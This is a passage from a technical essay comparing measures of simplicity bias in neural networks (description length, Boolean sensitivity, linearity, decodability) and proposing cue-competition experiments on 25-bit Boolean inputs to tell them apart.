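Another estimate is the number of parameters in the smallest network that can learn the cue. Scimeca and colleagues define a cue's complexity as the Kolmogorov complexity of the simplest model that fits it almost perfectly. Since they couldn't search over all models, they trained ResNet20 image networks of various widths and took the smallest one with a training error below 1% for each cue. That network had 1,200 parameters for colour and 17,600 for shape.

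The size of the smallest network that learns a cue depends on the training procedure and the kind of network. A smaller network might be able to represent the cue even though training doesn't find the right weights. The result also depends on how size is counted. On 25 bits, a single threshold unit computes the majority with 25 weights and a threshold, or 26 numbers. XOR of two of the bits needs two hidden units, and a fully connected network of that size has 55 numbers, so the majority is smaller. But only eight of those 55 need to be nonzero, so XOR is smaller if zeros aren't counted. A signed majority is the same size as a plain one, because negative and positive weights count the same.

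### Prequential coding

Prequential coding estimates description length from how quickly a network learns. It works like the online code in the previous section, except that Alice and Bob train the whole network from the raw inputs instead of a probe on fixed activations. If p<sub>i</sub> is the network after training on the first i − 1 examples, the cost of sending N labels is

L<sub>preq</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> −log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>i</sub>(y<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>).

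The cost splits into a part for the network and a part for the labels, as follows:

1. Each term is the network's loss on an example that it hasn't seen yet. Adding up the terms gives the area under the learning curve, which plots loss on new examples against the number of training examples.
2. Once Bob has the labels, he can train the final network p<sub>N</sub> himself, using the same starting weights and random choices as Alice. So, as *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) explains, the message lets him reconstruct the network as well as the labels.
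3. If Bob had started out with the final network, the labels would have cost only Σ<sub>i</sub> −log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>N</sub>(y<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>).
4. The difference is the cost of describing the network:

L(p<sub>N</sub>) ≈ Σ<sub>i</sub> [log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>N</sub>(y<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>) − log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>i</sub>(y<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>)].

The description length is the excess loss, which is the loss at each point of the learning curve minus the final loss, summed over all the examples. If a network guesses a yes/no cue for 100 examples and its loss then falls steadily from 1 bit to 0 over the next 200, the description length is 100 + 100 = 200 bits. If the cue is perfectly predictive and the network learns it completely, the final loss is close to zero, so the whole message counts as description.

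*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) shows how much the choice of code matters. Sending the 50,000 training labels of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, takes 166 kilobits without a model. Writing out the weights at 32 bits each takes more than 428 megabits for a network with 92.9% test accuracy. The prequential code for a network with 93.3% accuracy took 45.3 kilobits, including the implicit description of the network.

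Early mistakes can inflate the estimate. A large network trained on a few examples may assign high probabilities to wrong labels, and giving the correct label a probability of 1% adds 6.6 bits. One of Blier and Ollivier's networks predicted new labels better than guessing after 1,000 examples, but needed 5,000 to make up for its early losses. They reduced the added length by switching between models during the transmission.

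Subtracting the final loss is also a heuristic. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the same subtraction but describes it as "not rigorous" and suitable only for crude estimates. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, point out that the message encodes only labels, not weights. They prove that, on average, the excess is at least the description length of the trained weights, in a code based on how often the training algorithm produces each set of weights. The proof requires that the network fit the labels well and that its weights not nearly reveal them. In their CIFAR-100 experiments, three badly underfitted networks had a negative excess, which cannot be a description length.

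Yang and colleagues' theorem is of little use in a competing-cue experiment. Its description length counts only the information that the labels add to the inputs. This is zero when a fixed cue determines every label, and at most 8.2 bits when the experimenter draws the cue at random from the 300 parities.

### Does a learner's own description length explain its choices?

The size of the smallest network and the prequential code both come from training networks, so using them to predict which cue a network will choose may be circular. Marty and colleagues call a model simple if a network learns it from few examples. Under this definition, the hypothesis that training favours the shorter cue becomes the hypothesis that training favours the cue that the network learns faster when each cue is presented alone.

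That hypothesis can be tested, because the experimenter measures each cue separately before the two compete. Marty and colleagues tested a version of it, in which their estimates predicted how much data image networks needed before they switched cues. But the hypothesis doesn't explain why one cue takes fewer examples to learn than the other. That cue might be more linear, more decodable or less sensitive, and its prequential code would be shorter in each case. Code length should therefore correlate with choice even if only one of those three properties determined the choice.

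Description length overlaps especially closely with decodability, because the online code for probes uses the same formula. The two codes will probably rank most pairs of cues in the same order. Their rankings could differ when one cue is hard to read from the untrained network but the hidden layers quickly learn to compute it.

The usual reply is that description length should be measured relative to the learner. Kolmogorov complexity depends on a choice of language, and nothing in its definition favours any particular one. If the aim is to predict what a network will do, the network and its training algorithm are a sensible choice. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) treats the prequential code length as the information content of a dataset relative to a learning algorithm. Marty and colleagues note that their description lengths depend on the learner,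 because a learning algorithm can have built-in prior knowledge of the task.

The description length of the parity cue depends on the learner used to encode it, just as it depends on the choice of language. Suppose a learner starts with the 300 candidate parities on 25 bits as equally likely and drops each one that a label contradicts. The probability it gives to the whole sequence of labels is the share of candidates that survive, which ends at 1 in 300. Its prequential code length is therefore log<sub>2</sub> 300, or about 8.2 bits, the same as the code within the family. A neural network that guesses for its first 500 examples needs at least 500 bits for the same cue. Both figures are description lengths, and they differ because the first learner starts with the family built in.

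A complete description would also include the learner. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) points out that the prequential length plus the length of the learning algorithm is an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of the data. The length of the algorithm cancels out when the experimenter compares two cues with the same learner, but the difference between two upper bounds does not determine the difference between the two complexities.

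The reply seems right to me as far as prediction goes, but it gives up a good deal.

Measuring description length with a network makes simplicity a property of the cue and the learner together, so a cue can become simpler when the experimenter changes the architecture, the initial weights or the learning rate. The claim that networks prefer simple cues then no longer means that they prefer cues that are simple by an independent standard. One partial check is to measure description length with one kind of network and use it to predict which cues another kind will prefer. Scimeca and colleagues measured complexity only with ResNet20, and colour, the simplest cue by that measure, also won in a plain feedforward network and a vision transformer. But colour won so completely in those two networks that the results could not show any order among the other cues.

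The concession also affects the argument about learned goals. Carlsmith's figure of 50 bits for naming a goal is a code length within a family, like log<sub>2</sub> 300 for the parities. If the relevant length is instead relative to the training process, a goal with a short name may still be slow to learn, and comparing how long two goals take to state doesn't show which is simpler.

The code within families is better for building cue pairs, because the experimenter can fix it in advance and it does not depend on the network. The prequential length is still worth reporting as a measure of learning speed. The two measures may well disagree about the 25-bit pair, because the parity has the shorter code but a network probably needs fewer examples to learn the signed majority, which is linear.

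## Sensitivity and its average, minimum and maximum versions

An experimenter can calculate a cue's sensitivity from its truth table, without choosing a description language or training a network. But a cue has a separate sensitivity at every input, and the average, minimum and maximum of those values can rank two cues in opposite orders.

### Counting the flips that matter

The sensitivity of a cue at an input is the number of bits that would change the cue's value if flipped one at a time. At the input 110, the majority of three bits has sensitivity 2, because flipping either 1 changes the majority and flipping the 0 does not. The average, maximum and minimum sensitivity are the mean, highest and lowest values over all inputs. The sensitivity profile records how many inputs have sensitivity 0, how many have sensitivity 1, and so on.

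The first bit has a sensitivity of 1 at every input, and a parity of k bits has a sensitivity of k at every input, so the average, minimum and maximum sensitivity are equal for each of these cues.

In a block of 25 bits, a single flip changes the majority only when the vote is 13 to 12, and then flipping any of the 13 bits on the winning side changes it. The vote is this close for 2 × 5,200,300 of the 33,554,432 inputs, or 31%. These inputs have a sensitivity of 13 and the other 69% have a sensitivity of 0, so the average sensitivity is 13 × 0.31, or 4.03.

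| Cue on 25 bits | Average | Minimum | Maximum | Inputs with sensitivity 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Parity of two bits | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0% |
| Majority, plain or signed | 4.03 | 0 | 13 | 69% |
| Parity of all bits | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0% |

Adding irrelevant bits to the input doesn't change any number in the table, so an experimenter can put two cues in separate blocks of bits without altering either cue's sensitivity.

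*Central Limit Theorem and Majority* (Bun, 2022) approximates the average sensitivity of a majority of n bits as √(2/π) × √n, or about 0.8√n. As n grows, both the average sensitivity and the share of inputs with zero sensitivity rise, so the majority becomes more complex by the first measure and simpler by the second. At 101 bits, the average sensitivity is 8.04 and 84% of inputs have zero sensitivity.

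Average sensitivity is also a kind of frequency. If the bits and the output take the values +1 and −1, every cue is a weighted sum of parities of subsets of the bits, and the squared weights add up to 1. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) shows that the average sensitivity equals the average size of those subsets, counting each by its squared weight. A parity of many bits is like a high-frequency wave because flipping any one of those bits changes its sign. For example, the majority of three bits is (x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> + x<sub>3</sub> − x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>x<sub>3</sub>)/2. Each squared weight is 1/4 and the subsets have sizes 1, 1, 1 and 3, so the average sensitivity is 1.5. It also follows that any cue that outputs both values equally often has an average sensitivity of at least 1, and that only a single bit or its inverse has exactly 1.

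*Average sensitivity and noise sensitivity of polynomial threshold functions* (2009) covers both average sensitivity and noise sensitivity, which is the probability that the cue changes when random noise can flip many bits at once. If the noise flips each bit with a probability of 1%, the parity of two bits changes 2% of the time and the majority of 25 bits changes about 4% of the time. With a flip probability of 30%, the parity changes 42% of the time and the majority about 37%, so which cue is more sensitive depends on the amount of noise.

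### Why transformers might favour insensitive cues

In a transformer, each position of the input collects information from other positions through attention, which is a weighted average. If attention is spread over n bits, each bit contributes about 1/n of the average, and flipping one hardly affects the output. The network can compensate with large weights or with layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a position's activations and divides by their standard deviation. Dividing by a very small standard deviation magnifies small differences.

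Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, prove that a transformer needs at least one of these to compute a cue whose average sensitivity grows nearly in proportion to n. They also prove that the magnification is fragile, because a small random change to the weights usually makes the standard deviation larger. Suppose the correct outputs are +1 and −1, and someone moves the weights a small distance in a random direction. For long enough inputs, the average squared change in the output is at least about

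(average sensitivity) / n,

minus a term that shrinks exponentially with the network's width. This holds however small the distance is. For the parity of all n bits, the bound is about 1, which is the error of a network that outputs 0 for every input. For the first bit it is 1/n and for the majority about 0.8/√n. Both approach zero, so the theorem predicts no difficulty with either cue.

This yields a prediction about training only if training tends to end in flat regions, where small changes to the weights have little effect on the loss, and Hahn and Rofin state the prediction with that condition. Their theorem describes the loss around a solution, not the path training takes to reach it, and it covers only transformers in which every position can attend to every other.

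Their experiments used inputs of 4 to 30 bits. The sensitivity of the loss to weight changes rose steadily with input length for parity, but was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose for the first bit and the majority. They also trained transformers on part of the truth table of a random 10-bit function. The networks filled in the rest with a function of lower average sensitivity than the original, and this sensitivity fell further as the number of training examples decreased. This agrees with *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022), which reports that transformers fit random labels with less sensitive functions than LSTMs (an older kind of sequence network) do.

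Parity also shows that a short description does not make a cue easy for a transformer. Hahn and Rofin point out that two nested majority votes can compute parity. The first vote checks, for each 1, whether more than half of all the 1s appear at or before its position. The second checks whether most of the 1s pass, which happens exactly when the number of 1s is odd. This rule takes a few lines in a programming language modelled on transformers. Transformers learn majority votes easily, but they struggle with this combination. Hahn and Rofin conclude that description length may still play a role but probably can't explain the difficulty of parity.

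Sensitivity also depends on the output format. If the network writes the running parity after each bit, each output depends only on the previous output and the next bit, so each step has low sensitivity. With this format, Hahn and Rofin found that solutions stayed flat even for inputs of around 300 bits. An experiment that relies on a cue's sensitivity should therefore require a single label with no intermediate steps.

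### Inputs that no single flip can change

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, look at the whole sensitivity profile instead of the average. They prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely computes a function with many zero-sensitivity inputs, once the inputs are long enough. If the network has width D and L layers, and N is the length of the input, there are at least

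N<sup>(D−1)/(2L) − 5</sup>

such inputs for every sufficiently large N.

The proof starts with a single input. The weight settings that produce strong magnification fill only a small volume, so the chance that some flip changes the output at that input shrinks as a power of N. Kövér and colleagues then consider a polynomial number of inputs at each length. The chances of failure sum to a finite number over all lengths, so with probability 1 failures occur at only finitely many lengths.

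So almost no weight setting computes a cue with fewer zero-sensitivity inputs than this at every length. Kövér and colleagues require the output to clear a fixed margin on each side of the decision threshold, so a network whose answers are correct but less and less confident doesn't count.

| Cue on N bits | Average sensitivity | Zero-sensitivity inputs | Theory for long inputs | Training on 100 bits |
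|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of all bits | N | none | ruled out | not learned |
| First bit | 1 | none | ruled out | learned perfectly |
| Majority | about 0.8√N | nearly all | not ruled out | learned perfectly |

The first bit is ruled out because it has no zero-sensitivity inputs, even though its average sensitivity is the lowest possible for a balanced cue and Hahn and Rofin's theorem allows it. The same reasoning rules out any other single bit and every parity of a fixed number of bits. The majority has many zero-sensitivity inputs, so it passes, although Kövér and colleagues only conjecture that a positive volume of weight settings computes it.

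They also check that the result isn't just due to there being more insensitive functions than sensitive ones. A Boolean function drawn uniformly at random has only about a 63% chance of having at least one zero-sensitivity input, whereas for a random transformer the probability is 1 at long input lengths. In experiments with 100-bit strings and four ways of choosing the initial weights, most strings had a sensitivity of 0 or close to it.

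The comparison between the first bit and the majority depends on an idealisation. Implementations of layer normalisation usually add a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, but Kövér and colleagues' theorem about profiles sets ε to 0. They prove that when ε is positive, a single flip can change the output by at most a constant divided by N, so at long lengths the network can't compute any cue that varies, including the majority. The theory for positive ε therefore gives no reason to prefer the majority to the first bit, and their experiments with random networks used a small positive ε.

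### The first bit against the majority

Testing the first bit against the majority separates the versions of sensitivity. The average and maximum versions rank the first bit as simpler, while the minimum version and the share of zero-sensitivity inputs rank the majority as simpler. Both cues have a linearity of 100% and short descriptions (4.6 bits for the first bit and 0 for the majority, in the code within families for 25-bit inputs). If training favours low average sensitivity, the first bit should win, but if it favours cues with many zero-sensitivity inputs, the majority should win.

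The same split occurs between the parity of two bits and the signed majority. On 25 bits, the parity has the lower average sensitivity (2 against 4.03), but only the signed majority has inputs with zero sensitivity. Researchers who say sensitivity predicts a win for the parity have to specify the average version.

The theorem about profiles doesn't itself predict that the majority will win at the input lengths used in experiments. A network of width 512 with 6 layers should have at least N<sup>37.6</sup> zero-sensitivity inputs. Until N reaches about 310, that is more than all 2<sup>N</sup> possible inputs, so the guarantee cannot hold at 100 bits. Kövér and colleagues don't calculate the length at which it begins to hold, so that length could be much greater than 310.

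Short inputs are easier because of how attention works. To read the first bit, the network must give its position a large attention weight. Each weight is the exponential of a position's score, divided by the sum of the exponentials for all positions. If 100 other positions have equal scores, the first position's score must exceed theirs by ln 100, or 4.6, to receive half of the attention. With 10,000 others, it needs a lead of 9.2. A network with fixed parameters can only produce a limited lead, so in long enough inputs the other positions receive most of the attention. But a network trained at one length only needs the lead for that length, and a lead of 4.6 is apparently easy to learn.

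"Almost no weight setting" also doesn't apply at a single length. If a network computes the first bit of 100-bit strings with some margin, it still does so after a small enough change to its weights, so such settings fill a positive volume. The volume is zero only for settings that have to work at every length. Kövér and colleagues argue that the bias should carry over to trained networks, because Bayesian updating can't give any probability to a set of weights that had none before training. They acknowledge that training is not exactly Bayesian updating, and the argument also depends on the strings being long.

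The profile version is the hypothesis that, even at moderate lengths, training favours the cue with more zero-sensitivity inputs. This goes beyond the theorem, but the skew toward zero in random networks at 100 bits makes it plausible. Kövér and colleagues showed that transformers can learn both cues, but they trained on each cue alone, so they did not test which one training favours when both are available.

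Decodability could confound a test of this hypothesis. A probe on the raw bits learns a single bit from far fewer examples than a majority. In an untrained transformer, the majority may be easier to decode, because evenly spread attention gives the final position something close to a count of the 1s. If the trained network then relied on the majority, decodability could be the reason, so the experimenter would have to probe the untrained network for both cues.

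### Counterparts for images

Image pixels can take many values, so there is no single flip to count, but one substitute is to change one piece of the input at random. Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, measure how much a network's output responds to random changes in its tokens, which are small patches in an image and words or word fragments in text. They found that transformers were less sensitive than several other kinds of network on both images and text. They compared networks, but the measure would also apply to cues. A watermark in one patch resembles the first bit, because changing that patch can always remove it. A colour that fills the whole object is more like the majority, because usually no single patch decides it. The average and minimum versions could therefore disagree about images too.

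Frequency is another substitute, but the word has two meanings. Image frequency is how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to the next, so fine stripes have a high image frequency. Function frequency is how quickly a network's output changes as the input changes. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) measured function frequency in image classifiers and confirmed that they tend to learn low-frequency functions first, which is known as spectral bias. Changes to training that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to raise the function frequency overall but lower it near examples of each class. As with bits, an average can hide what happens at particular inputs. Hahn and Rofin regard the transformer's bias toward low sensitivity as the counterpart of spectral bias for sequences.

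Slope, a third substitute, is the change in output per unit change in input. Unlike bit-flip sensitivity, it depends on the scale of the inputs. Giving a bit the values 0 and 4 instead of 0 and 1, as in the scaling test of decodability, cuts the average slope of a cue equal to that bit from 1 to 1/4. Even coding the bit as −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1 halves the slope.

Scaling a cue can therefore separate slope from bit-flip sensitivity. If models prefer the cue with lower slope, they should prefer the one with the larger scale, as Hermann and colleagues found. Bit-flip sensitivity predicts that scaling won't change the preference. Decodability also predicts a preference for the larger scale, so scaling doesn't separate it from slope.

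*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) identifies another weakness of slope as a measure of a network's simplicity. Measures based on the size of output changes can't distinguish a complex function from a simple one with large outputs. For example, as x goes from 0 to 1, the straight line 10x rises by 10. The wave 0.5 sin(6πx) completes three cycles, but its rises and falls add up to only 6, so a measure of total change ranks the straight line as more complex.

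Chang and colleagues instead split images into low, middle and high frequency bands, gradually replace one band of an image with the same band from another image, and measure how much the output changes. Their simplicity score is the sensitivity to low frequencies divided by the sensitivity to high ones, so multiplying all the outputs by 10 doesn't change it. They tested it on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by replacing its activation functions with smoother ones. In a ResNet-50 version, the score rose steadily from 1.59 to 2.42 as the functions became smoother, while an earlier measure based on output changes stayed at 0.31 or 0.32. In a ResNet-101 version, the new score rose from 0.57 to 1.34 but dipped along the way.

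This score depends on image frequency, so it can conflict with the other measures of simplicity. For example, a cue might be whether a faint checkerboard pattern has light or dark squares in the corners. This cue is linear, because it can be computed by summing the pixels with weights of alternating sign, and it has a short description. But it lies entirely in the high frequencies, so a network that relies on it would score as complex.

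## Three cue pairs on which the four measures predict different winners

Some of the measures are mathematically related, which limits the cue pairs an experimenter can build. Three pairs are still enough to give each measure its own pattern of predicted winners.

### Which disagreements are possible

A cue's average sensitivity never exceeds its degree, which is the degree of the polynomial that equals the cue. This is because average sensitivity is a weighted average of subset sizes, as the previous section explained, and the degree is the largest of those sizes. XOR of two bits has degree 2, so its average sensitivity is at most 2. A cue with a high degree can still have a low average sensitivity. For example, the cue that equals the first bit, inverted whenever the other 24 bits are all 1, has degree 25 and an average sensitivity barely above 1.

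A single bit has the lowest degree and the lowest average sensitivity of any balanced cue (one that equals 1 on half of all inputs), so pairing it with another balanced cue cannot make the two measures predict different winners. Other pairs can separate them. For example, the majority of 25 bits has a higher degree than the parity of eight bits (25 against 8) but a lower average sensitivity (4.03 against 8).

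Linear cues have a tighter limit. Among all the cues on n bits that a weighted sum and a threshold can compute, the majority has the highest average sensitivity, about 0.8√n. The argument combines two results in *Analysis of Boolean Functions* with a relabelling of the bits:

1. Inverting an input bit does not change a cue's average sensitivity. So we can invert every bit that has a negative weight, after which changing a bit from 0 to 1 never changes the cue from 1 to 0.
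2. Treat the bits as votes and the cue's value as the result. If flipping a bit would change the result, that bit voted for the winning side. If flipping it would not, the bit is equally likely to have voted either way. Average sensitivity is therefore the average number of votes for the result minus the average number against it.
3. On any input, this margin is largest when the result goes to the side with more votes. The majority does that on every input, so no linear cue can beat it.

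*Open Problems in Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) lists this as the easy case of a conjecture by Gotsman and Linial about thresholds on polynomials of any degree. *A Structure Theorem for Poorly Anticoncentrated Gaussian Chaoses* (2012) notes that Gotsman and Linial already knew the linear case.

Short blocks therefore cannot set linearity against average sensitivity with XOR as the less sensitive cue. XOR has an average sensitivity of 2, which the majority first exceeds at seven bits, with 2.19. The five-bit experiment in the first section gave its linear cue only three bits, where average sensitivity is at most 1.5 for a linear cue. Any cue with an average sensitivity above 4.03 is more sensitive than every linear cue on 25 bits.

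The same limit bounds a linear rule's accuracy on a parity of eight bits. Two inputs that differ in one bit have different parities, so a linear rule is right on both only if its output changes between them. If its output stays the same, it is right on exactly one. A linear rule on eight bits has an average sensitivity of at most 2.19, so its output changes for at most 2.19/8, or 27%, of such pairs. Its accuracy is therefore at most 27% plus half of the remaining 73%, which is 63.7%. The rule "output 1 when at most three of the eight bits are 1" reaches this bound, getting 163 of the 256 patterns right.

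Huang (2019), in *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture*, proved that a cue's maximum sensitivity is at least the square root of its degree, which settled a question that had been open for almost thirty years. Earlier work had shown that maximum sensitivity is at most the square of the degree. Each measure therefore limits the other. For example, a cue with a maximum sensitivity of 3 has a degree of at most 9.

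Degree and maximum sensitivity can still rank a particular pair differently. For example, one cue divides 25 bits into five groups of five and equals 1 when every group contains at least one 1. It has degree 25 but a maximum sensitivity of only 5, the lowest that Huang's theorem allows for that degree. The parity of six bits has degree 6 and a maximum sensitivity of 6, so it is simpler by degree and more complex by maximum sensitivity. The grouped cue equals 1 on 85% of inputs, so an experimenter would need to adjust it before using it. Huang's theorem sets no lower limit on average sensitivity, as the nearly single-bit cue of degree 25 shows.

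Description length is only loosely related to the other measures. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* notes that functions with low sensitivity have low Kolmogorov complexity, but that the converse does not always hold. "Low" here is relative to a truth table with millions of entries, so 8 bits and 25 bits are both very low. The relationship therefore still allows many cue pairs that differ by tens of bits. None of these results covers decodability, which depends on the network.

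### Five cues on 25 bits

The table below gives the values for five cues, each computed from a block of 25 bits. Linearity is the accuracy of the best threshold rule. Description length is the length of the within-family code from the section on description length, excluding the bits that name the family.

| Cue | Linearity | Decodability | Description length | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
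| Majority | 100% | must be measured | 0 bits | 4.03 |
| Signed majority | 100% | must be measured | 25 bits | 4.03 |
| XOR of two bits | 75% | must be measured | 8.2 bits | 2 |
| Parity of eight adjacent bits | 63.7% | must be measured | 4.2 bits | 8 |
| Balanced table on four bits, not linearly separable | at most 93.75% | must be measured | 27.2 bits | about 2.1, at most 4 |

The parity of eight adjacent bits has a short code because the code only has to specify one of 18 starting positions. If the eight bits could be anywhere in the block, there would be 1,081,575 choices and the code would take 20 bits, close to the signed majority's 25.

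The lookup table must not be equivalent to a linear cue. Besides the 252 tables that ignore at least one bit, the experimenter has to discard 64 that are weighted votes in which one bit counts double, because a threshold rule computes these exactly. That leaves 12,554 tables, so the code is 27.2 bits, not the 27.3 in the earlier table. A threshold rule may still get 15 of the 16 patterns right on a nonlinear table, so it would be sensible to discard tables on which some threshold rule scores above 75%. Some suitable tables remain, such as the XOR of the first two bits, inverted when the other two are both 1. Each halving of the list of acceptable tables shortens the code by one bit.

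The table's average sensitivity cannot exceed 4, because the cue depends on only four bits. Every acceptable table is therefore less sensitive than the majority of 25 bits, although the acceptable table for four-bit parity is only slightly less sensitive. Discarding tables with an average sensitivity above 3 would widen the gap.

### The three pairs

The three pairs are an original proposal, not a published experiment. Their predicted outcomes come from calculation, and no training runs stand behind them.

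Each input has 50 bits, with cue A in one block of 25 and cue B in the other. To make a training example, the experimenter picks a label by coin toss and then draws each block at random from the strings for which its cue gives that label. Both cues then have a predictivity of 1. Because every cue in the table is balanced, each block on its own looks like 25 random bits. A conflict input combines a block drawn for one label with a block drawn for the other.

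| Pair | Cue A | Cue B | Linearity favours | Decodability favours | Description length favours | Average sensitivity favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Signed majority | XOR of two bits | A | A (expected) | B | B |
| 2 | Majority | Four-bit table, after pretraining on it | A | B (if pretraining works) | A | B |
| 3 | Signed majority | Parity of eight bits, after pretraining on it | A | B (if pretraining works) | B | A |

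In pair 1, the network starts untrained. Decodability should favour the signed majority, because a random layer passes on each bit fairly directly and a probe only has to estimate 25 weights. To read the XOR, a probe has to find the product of the right two bits among 300 possible pairs, and a random layer carries only weak traces of such products. The experimenter has to check this prediction with probes.

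In pairs 2 and 3, the network first learns to output cue B while block A is random. The experimenter then replaces the output layer, since otherwise the network would solve the task before the competition began. Pretraining changes how easily a probe can read cue B, but not the cue's linearity in the raw inputs, its code within families or its average sensitivity. Without pretraining, decodability would probably favour cue A in all three pairs, as linearity does.

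Pretraining may not reverse the ranking, since a majority is easy to read even from a network that never learned it (see the section on decodability). If cue A is still easier to read with probes, the experimenter should either pretrain for longer or change the decodability prediction for that pair to A before the competition starts.

### Reading the eight possible outcomes

With the winning cue of each pair listed in order, linearity predicts AAA, decodability ABB, description length BAB and average sensitivity BBA. Any two of these patterns differ on exactly two pairs. Three pairs have eight possible outcomes, so four match no measure.

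| Outcome | Matches | Opposite of |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | linearity | – |
| ABB | decodability | – |
| BAB | description length | – |
| BBA | average sensitivity | – |
| AAB | none | average sensitivity |
| ABA | none | description length |
| BAA | none | decodability |
| BBB | none | linearity |

Each of the last four outcomes refutes every account in which one of the four measures alone determines the choice. For example, AAB contradicts linearity on pair 3, decodability on pair 2, description length on pair 1 and average sensitivity on all three.

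Two pairs would be enough to identify the measure if one of the four were known to be right. On pairs 1 and 2, the predicted winners are AA for linearity, AB for decodability, BA for description length and BB for average sensitivity. These are all the possible outcomes, so any result would match one of the measures, even if the network's choices had nothing to do with any of them. The third pair adds outcomes that none of the four measures predicts.

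The third pair also makes a single error detectable. Every predicted pattern has an even number of Bs, so if noise or a faulty control reverses one pair's result, the outcome has an odd number of Bs and matches none of the predictions. With only two pairs, the same error would produce the pattern predicted by a different measure. Two errors among three pairs would still go unnoticed, because they would turn one measure's pattern into another's.

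The check is weaker than it may look, because even if the network's choices were effectively random, they would match one of the measures half the time. Repeating the experiment with new signs, positions and tables would help detect random choices, but it would not help if some other property of these cue families consistently produced the same outcome. A match with one measure would therefore justify building further pairs from other families.

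An odd number of Bs would not show that simplicity is irrelevant either, because two measures might both influence the choice. On the pair where they agree, the cue they both predict should win, and on the other two the winner depends on which influence is stronger. Linearity and decodability together could produce AAB or ABA, but not BAA or BBB. Each of the four unmatched outcomes contradicts one measure on every pair, and any two of the other three measures could together produce it. For AAB the contradicted measure is average sensitivity, so AAB would count against a mixture that includes it, but a mixture of linearity, decodability and description length could explain the result.

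### Other versions of the measures

These predictions depend on which version of each measure the experimenter uses. Some alternatives discussed in earlier sections give different patterns.

| Version | Pair 1 (A against B) | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial degree | 25 against 2 | 25 against at most 4 | 25 against 8 | BBB |
| Maximum sensitivity | 13 against 2 | 13 against at most 4 | 13 against 8 | BBB |
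| Share of inputs with zero sensitivity | 69% against 0% | 69% against at most 25% | 69% against 0% | AAA |

BBB therefore has a possible explanation, since polynomial degree and maximum sensitivity both predict it. Networks would also produce BBB if they simply preferred cues that depend on fewer bits, because cue B always uses at most eight bits and cue A always uses 25. The design can't separate these three explanations. An experimenter who gets BBB could follow up with the grouped cue from Huang's theorem, which has low maximum sensitivity and high degree.

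The share of inputs with zero sensitivity is the more serious problem because it predicts AAA, as linearity does. If cue A won every time, linearity and this version of sensitivity would explain the result equally well. Parities have no inputs with zero sensitivity, as the previous section showed. In a balanced four-bit table, at most 4 of the 16 patterns can have zero sensitivity. Such a pattern must have the same value as its four neighbours, and the eight patterns with each value have room for only two of these.

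A fourth pair could separate them. Cue A would be a single bit, which is linear but has no inputs with zero sensitivity. Cue B would be the XOR of two majorities, each over its own 25 bits. It is nonlinear, but no single flip changes it unless one of the votes is 13–12, so it has zero sensitivity on 0.69 × 0.69, or 48%, of inputs. The single bit is simpler by linearity and average sensitivity, and presumably by decodability in an untrained network. The XOR of majorities is simpler by the share of zero-sensitivity inputs.

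Description length has a different problem in fully connected networks. If the bits take the values −1 and +1, and the initial weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, inverting an input bit has the same effect as reversing the sign of every first-layer weight attached to it. The reversed weights are an equally likely starting point, so training treats a signed majority exactly like a plain one. The code within families assigns 25 bits to the signed majority and 0 to the plain one, but that difference cannot affect which cue such a network follows. By the same reasoning, it makes no difference to the network that the eight parity bits are adjacent.

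An experimenter could use a code that respects these symmetries and assigns 25 bits to either majority and 20 bits to a parity of any eight positions. Description length would still predict BAB, but the gaps would be about 17, 2 and 5 bits, and the 2-bit gap is too small to support a prediction. One way around this is to use a transformer that represents a 0 or a 1 in the same way wherever it occurs and adds a separate encoding of its position. Of the two majorities, only the signed one then needs information about positions.

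The other is to replace the four-bit table with a balanced table on six bits. Choosing six positions and half of the 64 patterns takes 78 bits, well above 25. A random table of this kind has an average sensitivity of about 3 and would rarely come close to 4.03, so average sensitivity still favours the table. The larger table also helps in an ordinary programming language, because the gap to the plain majority grows from about 27 bits to 78, or nearly ten characters of source code. The drawback is that the network has four times as many patterns to learn during pretraining.

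### Whether a network can learn the parity

Pair 3 works only if pretraining teaches the network the eight-bit parity. Parities are hard to learn from examples because partial progress doesn't lower the loss. If a network has found seven of the eight bits, their parity still matches the label only half the time.

Published results on shorter parities are mixed. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, transformers generalised almost perfectly on sparse cues such as the parity of four bits out of 40, while LSTMs overfitted. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by Simplicity*, trained transformers on the parity of four bits out of 20 while randomly flipping input bits. They ran 300 trials at each noise level, with varying hyperparameters, and a large fraction of the runs failed. Kövér and colleagues trained transformers on parities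 of 5, 10, 20 and 50 bits out of 100, using 10,000 training strings. The results followed the same pattern as for the parity of all 100 bits, which the transformers did not learn. The parity of eight bits out of 25 involves more bits than the four-of-40 parity that transformers learned, but in a shorter string.

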